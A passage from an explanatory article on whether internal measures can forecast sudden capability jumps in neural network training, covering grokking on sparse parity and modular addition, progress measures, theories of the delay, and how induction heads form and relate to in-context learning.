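| 0 | 1 | 49.99997% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 49.9998% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 49.97% |
| 0.97 | 33 | 49.1% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 34% |
| 0.995 | 200 | 6.5% |

Halfway through training, the relevant weights have doubled, but the error differs from 50% by only about two parts in a million. It would take around 60 billion test examples to distinguish a difference that small from chance. The error doesn't fall to 49% until about t = 0.97, then drops to 1% by about t = 0.996.

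Barak and colleagues prove in Theorem 6 that this pattern is general. For k of at least 3, the share of training time that remains once the error has reached 49% is at most of order m^(1−k/2), where m is the number of bits per block. With k = 3, this is 1/√m times a constant, and 1/√m is 1% for blocks of 10,000 bits. The theorem does not specify the constant, but the worked case leaves about 3% of training time, so the constant here is about 3. Blocks four times as long would roughly halve the remaining share, to about 1.4%. The jump therefore looks more abrupt as the input gets longer, though the weights follow the same smooth curve.

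In this idealised case, the relevant weight is a perfect progress measure. Since w = 1/(1 − t), the time left until the jump at t = 1 is 1/w. A plot of 1/w against time is a straight line falling to zero, so the jump can be predicted from the first few points, though not from the accuracy.

The loss in this example is exactly −w³, so it does fall, from −1 to −8 by the halfway point. But the outputs on individual inputs are typically around a million in size, positive or negative, and this noise hides the change. An engineer would need about 20 billion examples to see it. The plateau is therefore partly due to imprecise measurement of the loss, and in this example progress is far easier to detect in the weights.

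In some real networks, progress is visible in the error without a separate measure. Barak and colleagues trained wide networks on sparse parity, the same task on which other networks had plateaus. These networks raised each neuron's input to the k-th power and were trained with large batches. Their error fell steadily from the beginning, so sparse parity does not always produce a plateau.

### Where the explanation runs out

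The proofs cover only part of what the experiments showed. For ordinary two-layer networks, Barak and colleagues prove that training succeeds if the starting weights are all +1 or −1 and each batch has on the order of n^k examples. With 50 bits of which three matter, that is 125,000, before constants and logarithmic factors. Batches this large expose the Fourier gap, and the training procedure in the proof finds the relevant bits in its first step, then freezes the first layer and trains only the second. The proof confirms that the gradient contains the information needed to find the relevant bits. It doesn't cover the gradual accumulation over many small batches that seems to explain the experiments, which succeeded even with batches of a single example.

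A proof for the disjoint-PolyNet works at any batch size, but it requires a specially adjusted learning rate and an architecture that already divides the relevant bits among the blocks.

Kou, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems*, narrowed one of the gaps. They used a variant of gradient descent that ignores very small gradients and otherwise moves each weight by the same fixed amount, using only the sign of its gradient. They proved that this method matches the lower bound apart from logarithmic factors. But it still needs batches of around n^(k−1) examples, and the network's designer has to know how many bits matter, because each neuron raises its input to the k-th power.

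The measure relies on prior knowledge too. Barak and colleagues knew that the network had only one thing to learn and that a solution would depend on a few large weights, so a rising ρ was easy to interpret. In a network that is learning many things at once, weights move for many reasons, and the largest movement would not show which ability was developing.

Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, found that the measure fails even on a task closely related to the original. They trained small networks to tell whether two numbers between 0 and 47 have the same parity (both odd or both even). Unlike in the sparse parity experiments, the networks saw the same few hundred examples repeatedly, and they grokked, as with modular addition. Weight movement levelled off early in training and gave little sign of the later jump. This may be because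 fitting the training examples had already moved the weights a long way, so any further change was small by comparison.

Lin and Wang detected a change during that plateau by briefly raising or lowering the weight decay at different points in training and recording how much sooner or later the network generalised. In one run, which reached 95% accuracy on unseen examples at about step 9,600, early adjustments had no consistent effect. From around step 5,000 to 5,500 onwards, while accuracy was still at chance, stronger weight decay reliably brought generalisation forward and weaker weight decay delayed it. They had to train 3,310 altered copies of that run and record when each generalised, so the method can locate a hidden change only after the jump in accuracy.

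## What grows inside a network before it groks?

Nanda and colleagues trained a network on modular addition, worked out which algorithm it had learned, then went back through its checkpoints to see when each part appeared. Most of the algorithm formed during the plateau and was in place thousands of steps before the network could answer unseen questions.

Their one-layer transformer for addition modulo 113 had four attention heads and 512 neurons. They trained it on about 3,830 of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers (30%) and tested it on the rest. Every training step used all the training pairs, so each step was one epoch, or one pass through the training data. Training lasted 40,000 epochs. They set weight decay to 1, which at their learning rate shrinks every weight by 0.1% per step unless the gradient update offsets this.

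### Addition as rotation

The network places numbers around a circle. *From Approximation to Emergence* illustrates this with a seven-hour clock, on which the number *a* is an angle of *a*/7 of a full turn. Adding 5 and 4 means turning by 5/7 and then by 4/7. The total is 9/7 of a turn, which ends at the same place as 2/7, so the answer is 2, the value of 9 modulo 7.

The network represents each angle by its coordinates on the circle, a cosine and a sine. It combines two angles A and B using the addition formulas from school trigonometry:

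cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

The coordinates of 5 are (−0.22, −0.97) and those of 4 are (−0.90, −0.43). The formulas combine these into (−0.22, 0.97), the position of 2.

The network then gives every possible answer c a score, which is highest when c is at the same angle as the sum. For modulus P, the score is

score(c) = cos(2πk(a + b − c)/P)

where the frequency k is the number of times the numbers go round the circle as they run from 0 to P. The network uses several frequencies and adds up their scores. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, the scores are:

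| Answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

The right answer scores only 0.38 more than the highest-scoring wrong answers with frequency 1 alone, but 1.60 more with both frequencies, because wrong answers that score high at one frequency score low at the other. A single frequency would be much less reliable with 113 possible answers. For example, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14, almost as much as the right one, but −0.990 at frequency 35, so adding the two scores rules it out.

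### How the researchers confirmed the algorithm

Nanda and colleagues began with the embedding, the list of 128 numbers that the network uses to represent each input. They applied a Fourier transform to it, which breaks a pattern down into waves of different frequencies. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were strongly present, and the later parts of the network made significant use of five, which they called the key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula in just one frequency closely matched the neuron's activity. A weighted sum of five cosines, one for each key frequency, accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores.

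Such matches could be coincidental, so the researchers also ran ablations, in which a researcher deletes part of a network's computation and measures the effect. Deleting any one of the key frequencies from the output scores raised the loss considerably, while deleting any other frequency did not raise it. Deleting everything except the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70%. When the researchers removed the ten directions in the neurons' activity that carry the sines and cosines of the key frequencies, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 of a network that gives all 113 answers equal probability.

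Four more runs with different random seeds learned the same algorithm, but each used three or four frequencies of its own.

### Restricted and excluded loss

The ablations led to two progress measures, which anyone can calculate from a saved checkpoint without altering the training run.

- **Restricted loss** is the loss after deleting every frequency except the key ones from the output scores. It measures how well the network would do using only the circular algorithm.
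- **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training pairs after deleting only the key frequencies. It measures how well the network would do without the circular algorithm, and so how much it still relies on memorised answers.

Excluded loss is computed on the training pairs because memorised answers don't help on any others. Nanda and colleagues expected memorisation to be spread over so many frequencies that deleting five would barely affect it.

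They divided the run into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Flat | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

During memorisation, the network fits the training pairs without using the key frequencies, so excluded loss falls along with training loss. The next phase is called circuit formation, where a "circuit" is a set of components that together carry out an algorithm. As the circular algorithm develops, excluded loss rises, because the network increasingly relies on the key frequencies even for pairs it has already memorised. Training loss hardly changes while the circular algorithm replaces memorisation. The sum of the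 squared weights falls smoothly through this phase and then sharply during cleanup.

### Why accuracy jumps only during cleanup

On an unseen pair, the circular algorithm gives the right answer the highest score, but the weights that store memorised answers still make a contribution to the scores, which is meaningless because they were never fitted to that pair. Suppose their contribution adds 5 points to a wrong answer, while the circular algorithm's margin for the right answer grows from 0 to 4. The network still gets the pair wrong. If their contribution then falls to 3, the network gets it right, even if the circular algorithm has not improved further.

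Nanda and colleagues found direct evidence of this interference. When they kept only the key frequencies, intermediate checkpoints became more accurate. The network had therefore learned a general method before the interference ended.

Weight decay acts throughout training, but at first the gradient keeps restoring the memorising weights because they lower the training loss. Once the circular algorithm can fit the training pairs by itself, the memorising weights bring little benefit and weight decay removes them. This would explain why the researchers' networks did not grok without weight decay or another form of regularisation (a constraint that discourages complicated solutions). Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, worked as a substitute at two of the three strengths they tried.

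### Would these measures have given a forecast?

Restricted loss started to fall thousands of epochs before test loss did. But Nanda and colleagues could calculate it only because they had identified the key frequencies in the finished network. These frequencies differ between runs. In two of their other runs, they were 2, 9, 19 and 31, and 40, 44 and 53. Someone watching a run at epoch 5,000 would therefore not have known which frequencies to keep when calculating the loss.

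In a footnote, they describe avoiding this by calculating excluded loss separately for each of the 56 frequencies and taking the highest value, which gave broadly similar curves. This version needs no information from the end of the run, but it still depends on knowing that the solution will consist of a few frequencies.

A falling restricted loss suggests that the network is on its way to generalising, but Nanda and colleagues identified no level at which test accuracy must rise. They say that they lack a general notion of criticality, by which they mean a way to predict when the transition will happen. The end of memorisation does not predict the timing either, since all five runs finished memorising at around epoch 1,400 but grokked at different times.

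Their evidence about false alarms was also limited to one plotted run in which the network never grokked. That network was trained without weight decay, and its excluded loss never rose, as one would hope.

Sivasankar (2026), in *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, tested a related measure on a larger scale. The measure counts how many neurons share the same strongest frequency, or the equivalent of a frequency in tasks other than addition. An earlier version of the paper called this agreement a causal precursor of grokking and the earliest available predictor of it, but Sivasankar has withdrawn both claims. Of 180 runs, 179 grokked, and in all of those the network memorised its training data first. On average, memorisation preceded grokking by even longer than the agreement between neurons did. A change that comes before grokking is therefore weak evidence that a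 measure has detected the solution. The time at which neurons came to agree was also a poor predictor of when a particular run would grok, with a rank correlation of only 0.18.

Sivasankar's results also show that the measure depends heavily on knowing which structure to look for. Multiplication modulo a prime becomes addition of exponents if each number is written as a power of a suitable base. When the answers were listed in order of their exponents, the measure crossed its threshold before grokking in all 20 runs at modulus 97, by an average of 1,745 steps. When they were listed in numerical order, it did so in only three runs. Geometric measures such as the local learning coefficient don't require this knowledge because they are not based on a particular algorithm.

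Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Progress Measures*, propose a simpler measure, the average distance between the embeddings of consecutive numbers. They argue that frequency-based measures work because they indirectly capture how evenly the embeddings are spaced. Their measure changes at almost the same time as test loss, so it tracks the jump well but isn't an early sign of it. It could also fall just because weight decay is shrinking all the embeddings.

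### Why the general solution wins, but late

Nanda and colleagues described what happens during the delay in one task. Other researchers have tried to explain why the delay occurs, and their explanations have different implications for whether a precursor must exist.

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) calls a circuit efficient if it produces confident scores with small weights. Weight decay favours efficient circuits. In this account, grokking happens if the general circuit is more efficient than the memorising one but takes longer to learn. The network memorises first, then gradually shifts its weights to the general circuit.

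Memorising more examples takes larger weights, whereas the addition rule costs the same however many examples there are. There should therefore be a critical dataset size at which the two circuits are equally efficient. Varma and colleagues derived predictions from this and tested them on addition modulo 113:

- **Efficiency:** Networks trained on random labels, which they could only memorise, needed larger weights as the dataset grew. Networks that had learned the rule did not.
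- **Ungrokking:** The researchers trained a network until it had generalised, then continued training on a smaller set of examples. Below a certain size, its test accuracy collapsed to nearly zero.
- **Weight decay:** The size at which this happened was almost the same at different strengths of weight decay, as expected if it depends only on which circuit is cheaper.
- **Semi-grokking:** Near the critical size, at least six of 200 runs ended with clearly middling test accuracy, after a delay. The theory allowed for this but did not require it.

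Few theories of grokking have correctly predicted behaviour that nobody had seen before, so this is strong support. But the theory is mainly about which solution the network ends up with. It assumes that the general circuit is slow to learn without explaining why, so it implies that something grows during the plateau but does not predict how fast. Varma and colleagues also acknowledge that the theory relies on weight decay, while some networks grok without any, including the one in Power and colleagues' extreme division run. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself has a similar, weaker preference for efficient solutions.

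Whether a network groks also depends on how quickly it learns the rule compared with how quickly it memorises the training data. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) uses measured learning speeds to predict which sizes of network will show a delay. As predicted, the range of sizes that consistently grokked narrowed as the modulus increased. At moduli of 193, 197 and 199, no size tested showed a delay in all ten runs. A network that learns the rule as quickly as it memorises has no plateau during which a precursor could appear.

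### From fixed features to learned ones

*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) attributes the delay to a shift from "lazy" to "rich" training, and does not make weight decay central. A network's features are the properties of the input that its internal activations respond to. In lazy training, the network fits the data by recombining features that barely change from their random starting point. In rich training, the features themselves adapt to the task.

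Kumar and colleagues argue that grokking occurs when a network starts out lazy and its initial features suit the task poorly. The training set must also be large enough for the network to learn the rule eventually, but small enough that it fits the training examples before it generalises. This fits the results of Nanda and colleagues on addition modulo 113. Their networks grokked when trained on 30% to 50% of the pairs, generalised without a delay at 60% or more, and failed to generalise within 40,000 epochs at 10% or 20%.

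If the explanation is right, a network that starts in the rich regime should generalise without the delay. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing for the study of simplified networks, reports that Kumar and colleagues confirmed this in several settings. A network can be moved out of the lazy regime by, for example, starting with smaller weights or scaling down its output. On this explanation, the features have to change before the network can generalise, so a precursor should exist, although the change could begin only shortly before the jump.

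*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, 2025) describes the later stage more formally. A large network can fit the same training data with many settings of its weights, which form a connected surface of solutions. Training first moves the weights quickly to a lazy solution on this surface. Weight decay then moves them slowly along it, towards solutions with smaller weights. Training loss stays near zero during this slow phase, but the overall size of the weights should shrink, and anyone can measure that without understanding the task.

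### Formulas for the length of the delay

If the delay is the time that weight decay needs to shrink the weights, it should be possible to calculate it. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, derive this relationship:

delay ∝ (1/γ) · log(V_mem / V_post)

Here V is the sum of the squared weights, and γ is the rate at which V shrinks per step. In the experiments, V was 7.5 to 28.5 times as large at the end of memorisation as after grokking. At the fitted rate of 0.141% per step, V takes about 1,400 steps to shrink by a factor of 7.5 and about 2,400 steps to shrink by a factor of 28.5.

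Across 293 runs, the delay varied with weight decay, learning rate and the ratio of V much as the formula predicts. Forecasts of the delay made with the formula when memorisation finished were off by 34.6% on average over 60 runs. These forecasts require no knowledge of the algorithm that the network will learn. But V_post is not available until the network has grokked, so a forecaster has to estimate it. The formula also assumes that the network will eventually grok, so it does not by itself identify the runs that never will.

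*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) shows that a long delay can occur without weight decay. It uses a much simpler model that can be analysed almost completely. Each input contains one faint feature that always indicates the right label, along with many random features unrelated to the label. The model can quickly fit much of its training data using chance patterns in the random features. It learns to use the informative feature slowly, because that feature's influence is the product of two weights that both start small, similar to the products of weights in the worked example for sparse parity.

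Let θ be the contribution of the informative feature to the model's output, where θ = 1 means that this feature accounts for the whole label. Without weight decay, θ follows an S-shaped curve, and the time it takes to reach a level δ is approximately

T = ℓ · log[ (1 − θ₀)δ / (θ₀(1 − δ)) ], with ℓ = 1 / (2ε(1 − d/n))

where θ₀ is the starting value of θ, ε is the strength of the informative feature, d is the number of random features and n is the number of training examples. Halving the strength of the signal doubles the delay. Making the starting value ten times smaller adds only a fixed amount.

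Take one of their experimental settings, with 400 examples, 360 random features and a signal strength of 0.01, and suppose that θ starts at 0.001. Their formulas then give:

| Training time | θ | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,160 | 0.01 | 50.1% |
| 2,350 | 0.10 | 51.5% |
| 3,450 | 0.50 | 63% |
| 4,250 | 0.83 | 95% |

When θ has grown a hundredfold, to 0.10, accuracy is still barely above chance. In this model, θ has to grow before accuracy rises. Early in the run, θ grows by a nearly constant percentage per unit of time, so two early readings are enough to estimate when accuracy will rise.

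That forecast also depends on how strongly the random features interfere. With 395 random features instead of 360, a θ of 0.5 gives about 54% accuracy rather than 63%. As the number of random features approaches the number of examples, the model can learn the informative feature long before its test accuracy improves much. This resembles the cleanup phase in modular addition, where the network already had the general solution but something else was masking it.

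Weight decay can even prevent grokking here. At a strength of 0.001 in the 360-feature setting, it shrinks the informative feature's weights faster than training increases them, so the model never generalises. The main limitation is that Gning and Dohmatob supply the informative feature ready-made, whereas networks that learn modular addition or sparse parity have to construct theirs.

### Must a precursor exist?

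For the network that Nanda and colleagues trained, the state of training at epoch 1,400 already determines when it will grok. Chance enters their experiment through the starting weights and the choice of training pairs. After that, each step uses all the training pairs, so rerunning the same calculation from any checkpoint would give the same result. Copying the network and continuing to train the copy would show when grokking happens, but this is too slow to be useful as a forecast. The practical question is whether a quicker calculation exists.

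One approach is to change a network's internal structure and see whether the grokking delay changes. Howe (2026), in *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, trained a network on modular addition with a second objective that pulled together its representations of certain pairs of numbers. The pairs in each group had the same sum, the same difference or nothing in common.

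| Extra objective | Runs that grokked within 50,000 epochs |
|---|---|
| None | 10 of 10 |
| Group pairs by sum | 22 of 30 |
| Group pairs by difference | 14 of 15 |
| Group pairs at random | 0 of 20 |

Grouping by difference probably did little harm because subtraction uses the same circular representation of numbers as addition. The network could only memorise the random groups. Grouping by sum produced the fastest run, which grokked after 2,000 epochs, compared with 5,500 for the same seed without the extra objective. But it also made grokking less reliable than training without that objective. Howe attributes the failures to much larger weights, a side effect of the objective.

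To test whether only the size of the weights mattered, Howe forced ordinary runs to follow the same weight sizes as the runs grouped by sum. None of these 15 runs grokked. Weight size therefore affects the delay, but it isn't enough to predict whether a network will generalise. Measures of internal structure rose before accuracy in all 95 runs that Howe examined.

Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, went further by calculating part of the solution before training began. In their main task, a network had to combine two rearrangements of five objects and identify which of the 120 possible rearrangements resulted. From the task's symmetry, they derived a 16-dimensional subspace of the 120-dimensional embedding space that a network should need to solve the task. They measured alignment, the share of the embedding's squared size that lies within this subspace. In a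 random network, alignment is about 13%.

Ordinary networks memorised the training data by step 390 and grokked at a median of step 64,050. When Jeong and colleagues confined the embeddings to the calculated region, the median fell to step 150. Rotating the starting embeddings towards a random region of the same size did not help. Rotating the embeddings towards the calculated region partway through an ordinary run shortened the delay by a factor of 2.2 at step 5,000, but only 1.4 at step 30,000. The embeddings' alignment with that region is therefore causally linked to the delay, and a causal link is part of Nanda and colleagues' definition of a progress measure.

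Untouched networks had reached a median alignment of 54.5% when they grokked. For much of the delay, the structured part of their output depended mainly on whether a rearrangement was odd or even, which is too little information to get more than one answer in 60 right. The useful structure started growing in the middle of the delay but became larger than this odd-or-even part only near the jump in test accuracy. As in modular addition, the memorised part of the output disappeared just as test accuracy rose sharply.

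Jeong and colleagues also fitted a curve relating alignment at the start of training to the time of grokking, using only runs with altered starting points. The curve predicted a median of step 63,158 for ordinary runs, within 1.4% of the actual median. This is impressive for a group of runs, but the curve cannot distinguish between individual ordinary runs, because they all begin with about the same alignment yet grokked anywhere between step 27,600 and step 160,500.

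The method is also less informative about modular addition than about rearrangements. With a prime modulus, the calculated region is the sine and cosine of a single frequency. Any of the 56 frequencies qualifies, so the calculation cannot show which ones a particular network will use. For tasks without this kind of algebraic structure, Jeong and colleagues have no way to define the region.

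## What happens inside a language model before in-context learning appears?

Early in training, language models suddenly become much better at in-context learning, which means using information from earlier in the input to predict text better, without changing the weights. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) linked this jump to induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated sequences. Researchers understand this mechanism about as well as the one networks use for modular addition. The heads form during the jump, so any earlier sign would have to come from individual parts of the mechanism.

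### How an induction head works

Suppose a model has read "Anna Petrov rang. Anna" and has to predict the next token. An induction head makes "Petrov" more likely because that name followed "Anna" earlier in the text. This works even if the two names never appeared together in the training data.

The mechanism needs two attention heads in different layers. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information from each token to the next, so that every position also records what came before it:

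| Position | Token | Added by the previous-token head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anna | nothing |
| 2 | Petrov | "Anna came before" |
| 3 | rang | "Petrov came before" |
| 4 | . | "rang came before" |
| 5 | Anna | ". came before" |

In the later layer, the induction head compares the current token, "Anna", with these records. It finds a match at position 2 and copies the token there, "Petrov", to the output.

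One layer is not enough because an attention head weights each earlier position by comparing the information there with the information at the current position. Without the previous-token head in an earlier layer, position 2 would contain only "Petrov", and nothing would connect it to "Anna".

Several heads often share each role. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) describes a small model with two previous-token heads and two induction heads. Researchers have also tracked this model's development with the local learning coefficient, a geometric measure.

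To find induction heads, Olsson and colleagues gave models a string of random tokens followed by the same string again. A head's prefix-matching score is the average share of its attention that goes, during the repeat, to the token that followed the current token the first time. In the sequence 7 2 9 4 7 2 9, an ideal head attends from the second 7 to the first 2, from the second 2 to the first 9, and from the second 9 to the 4. A head that gives these tokens 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 of its attention has a score of 0.8. To count as an induction head, a head must also make the model more likely to predict the token it attends to.

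They measured the ability itself with a separate score, averaged over many texts:

in-context learning score = loss at token 500 − loss at token 50

A more negative score means that the extra text helps the model more. The loss is measured in nats because it uses natural logarithms. A score of −0.4 nats means that the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

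### The heads and the ability appear together

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers, from one-layer models to a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters. In models with more than one layer, the benefit from the extra text rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 in a narrow window early in training, then stayed there. They put this window at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training text, and roughly 1 to 3 billion in their small models. Induction heads formed in the same window.

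The change was large enough to show up in the overall training loss. A loss curve normally flattens steadily, but this one had a bump, where the loss briefly fell more steeply than just before or after.

The predictions changed as one would expect from induction heads. On the opening of a Harry Potter book, a model became better at completing "Dursleys", a name that had already appeared. It became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

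One-layer models never formed induction heads, showed no bump and gained little in-context learning. That fits the explanation, but one-layer models differ from deeper ones in many other ways. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture so that a single layer could do the whole job. A key is the information at a position that a head compares with the current token. In the modified models, each head could blend the key at position j with the one before it:

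new key at j = s · (key at j) + (1 − s) · (key at j − 1)

The model learned a value of s, between 0 and 1, for each head during training. With this change, one-layer models went through the jump, and two-layer models went through it earlier than usual. In-context learning improved at the same time as the induction heads formed.

This experiment gives evidence about whether the formation of the circuit caused the ability to develop. Barez and colleagues point out that deleting a head from a finished model can't show this, because it shows only that the model needs the head at that checkpoint.

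### Strong evidence in small models, weaker evidence in large ones

Olsson and colleagues also ran more than 50,000 ablations of individual attention heads in saved checkpoints. In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads, from the start of the jump until the end of training.

Ordinary transformers also have layers of neurons between their attention layers. In small models of this kind, removing induction heads reduced in-context learning too. But neurons can combine information from several heads, so it is harder to tell how much each head contributes. Olsson and colleagues considered this good evidence that induction heads contribute to in-context learning, but only suggestive evidence that they are the main mechanism.

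"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports no ablations for its full-scale models, which ranged from 13 million to 13 billion parameters. It also had only 14 or 15 checkpoints per model, each after twice as many training steps as the last. For most sizes, two consecutive checkpoints fell at about 2.1 billion and 4.3 billion tokens, so two changes could be 2 billion tokens apart and still seem to happen together.

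A shared cause is also possible. The jump may occur when a model learns to combine information across layers in general, which would allow induction heads and other mechanisms to form at the same time. Induction heads could then account for only part of the improvement in a large model.

The small models had 200 checkpoints each, one every 50 steps, and their induction heads still appeared in the same window as in-context learning. A rising prefix-matching score therefore helps explain the jump, but these results don't suggest that it would give useful advance warning.

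### Why the circuit forms suddenly

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (*What needs to go right for an induction head?*, 2024) trained small two-layer transformers on a simpler task to find out why induction heads form so abruptly. Each input contained two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the characters again. The network had to give that character's label. The labels changed at random from one input to the next, so memorising them did not help.

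At first, the networks learned only to choose one of the two labels in the input, which was right half the time. Accuracy plateaued at that level, then rose quickly to 99.99%.

Singh and colleagues then repeated the training with parts of the circuit clamped. They fixed some activations at ideal values from the first step, so the network had to learn only the rest. They divided the circuit into a previous-token part, a matching part that finds the right position, and a copying part that sends the label found there to the output.

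| Fixed from the start | Left to learn | Course of learning |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a jump lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Only where one previous-token head attends | Nearly everything | Similar plateau and jump |
| Previous-token part | Matching and copying | Sharper jump, about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying part | Previous-token part and matching | Short plateau, then a jump of about 50,000 iterations |
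| Previous-token part and copying | Matching | Nearly smooth |
| Previous-token part and matching | Copying | Smooth |

The jump disappeared, or nearly did, when the network had only matching or only copying left to learn. No experiment left only the previous-token part to learn, so the claim that it forms smoothly is inferred from the results for matching and copying.

A toy problem suggests why parts that are easy to learn separately can produce a plateau together: as in the disjoint-PolyNet, each one's growth depends on the others. Singh and colleagues used three vectors whose product had to match a target. With single numbers a, b and c instead of vectors, and a target of 1, the loss is ½(1 − abc)², and a changes at the rate

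da/dt = bc(1 − abc)

If a, b and c all start at 0.1, a initially grows at a rate of about 0.01. If b and c are instead fixed at 1, the initial rate is 0.9. The product then reaches one half in about 0.6 units of time, compared with 9.1 when all three have to grow. Similarly, a network gains little from finding the right position if it cannot yet copy what is there.

Singh and colleagues found that the parts of the circuit also jumped during ordinary training, so an engineer would not see them grow smoothly before the circuit works. The researchers took checkpoints from an unaltered run, replaced selected parts of the circuit with perfect versions, and measured the remaining loss. The copying part developed sooner than the rest, but it still had a plateau and a jump. The smooth curves appeared only when the rest of the circuit was in place throughout training.

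The toy problem behaves similarly. When all three numbers grow together, each takes about 5 units of time to go from 0.1 to 0.2, but only 1.4 to go from 0.5 to 0.9. But each number has already doubled when the product is still below 0.01, so a precise enough measurement of one part might give some warning, as the relevant weights do in sparse parity. Singh and colleagues did not test how much warning it would give.

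Which part of the circuit develops slowest also depends on the data. Training on more kinds of character slowed matching but not copying, while adding more possible labels slowed copying but not matching. Either change delayed the jump. Someone monitoring only one part could therefore see it develop at the usual time while another part delayed the whole circuit.

### Which part comes first?

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, studied a similar task mathematically. Their network, a simplified two-layer transformer, receives N pairs of items and labels, followed by one of the items, and has to produce that item's label. It has 28D² weights, where D is the length of the list of numbers that represents an item, so a network with D = 64 has 114,688 weights.

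Muşat and colleagues proved that training changes these weights in only 19 independent directions, however large the network is. The proof assumes that all weights start at zero, that each step uses the average gradient over all possible data, and that the data favour no particular direction in space. When they trained the network with ordinary random batches, only three of the 19 directions ended up with large values:

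- **α** makes each label attend to the item just before it, which is the job of a previous-token head.
- **β** makes the final item attend to the label whose recorded item matches it.
- **γ** sends the label found there to the output.

Training only these three produced almost the same curves, with the induction head forming slightly earlier. The other 16 directions were therefore not needed for the jump.

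The next proof concerns how long each of the three takes to reach a value of one half. It uses a simpler setting still, in which the three start at zero, the inputs do not overlap with one another, and the question is always about the last pair. The order is always γ, then β, then α:

T_γ ∝ N, T_β ∝ N², T_α ∝ N²

These relationships hold to within bounded factors when N is large. Doubling the number of pairs roughly doubles the wait for γ but quadruples the wait for the complete induction head.

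The output direction γ can grow early because it lowers the loss a little even before attention is trained. Untrained attention returns an average of everything in the input, including the right label, and passing on that average helps the prediction. In experiments by Singh and colleagues, networks reached a similar partial solution during the plateau, when they picked one of the two available labels.

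Once γ is in place, increasing β can improve the model's predictions by helping it find the right label. The signal for this is very weak at first, because each label's record of its own item is mixed with information about everything else before the label. The record gets weaker as the input gets longer, which accounts for the N². Once β has grown, the gradient on α is strong, and α rises quickly.

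In this model, the previous-token head is the last part to develop, so it would give the least warning. That seems to conflict with Howe's result in small transformers, where an alarm based on a previous-token head had a median lead of 975 steps. The training data may explain the difference. The artificial task rewards attention to the previous token only as part of the induction circuit, while ordinary text also rewards it for other reasons. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) suggests that one such reason is joining fragments of words into whole words.

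They also found that induction needs little more once this information exists. They took the output of a layer containing previous-token heads from a partly trained model and inserted it into the same model with its initial random weights. The highest prefix-matching score in the untrained later layers rose from 0.076 to 0.122. That is far too low for a working induction head, but it is a signal that training can strengthen.

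### Looking for notice in larger models

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) examined ten checkpoints from each of three models with about a billion active parameters. Previous-token and induction heads formed within roughly the first 2% of training. Xu also estimated how many independent directions each head's output varied in. For every induction head sampled from the finished models, this number was elevated at or before the first checkpoint where the head qualified as one. The checkpoints are too far apart to establish the order of these changes.

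"At or before" means the internal change may not have come first. In the Pythia model, for example, Xu examined no checkpoints between steps 512 and 3,000, so the order of any changes in that interval is unknown. Xu also selected the heads from the finished model, so the result doesn't measure false alarms from other heads.

It is also hard to choose which heads to watch, because the heads in the circuit change during training. The set of induction heads at formation overlapped with the final set by only about a third. Some strong early heads weakened, and other heads became induction heads later. A monitor would have to scan all the heads rather than follow a few known ones.

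Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that a simple equation using batch size and context size predicts when induction heads form, regardless of model size. Engineers choose batch size and context size before training starts, so this forecast needs no access to the network. For this particular jump, an internal measure is useful only if it improves on that forecast.

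### Does few-shot learning depend on induction heads?

In-context learning has two common meanings. Olsson and colleagues used it for the fall in loss over the course of a long text. Many other researchers use it for few-shot learning, in which a model works out a task from a few examples in its input. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", it should answer "Cairo", which it cannot produce by copying an earlier token.

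Olsson and colleagues found induction heads in large models that could do more than copy. One attended to the matching words in a translation, and another gave about 65% of its attention to earlier examples of the right category in an invented classification task. These cases made it plausible that the same heads support few-shot learning, but did not show how much of it depends on them.

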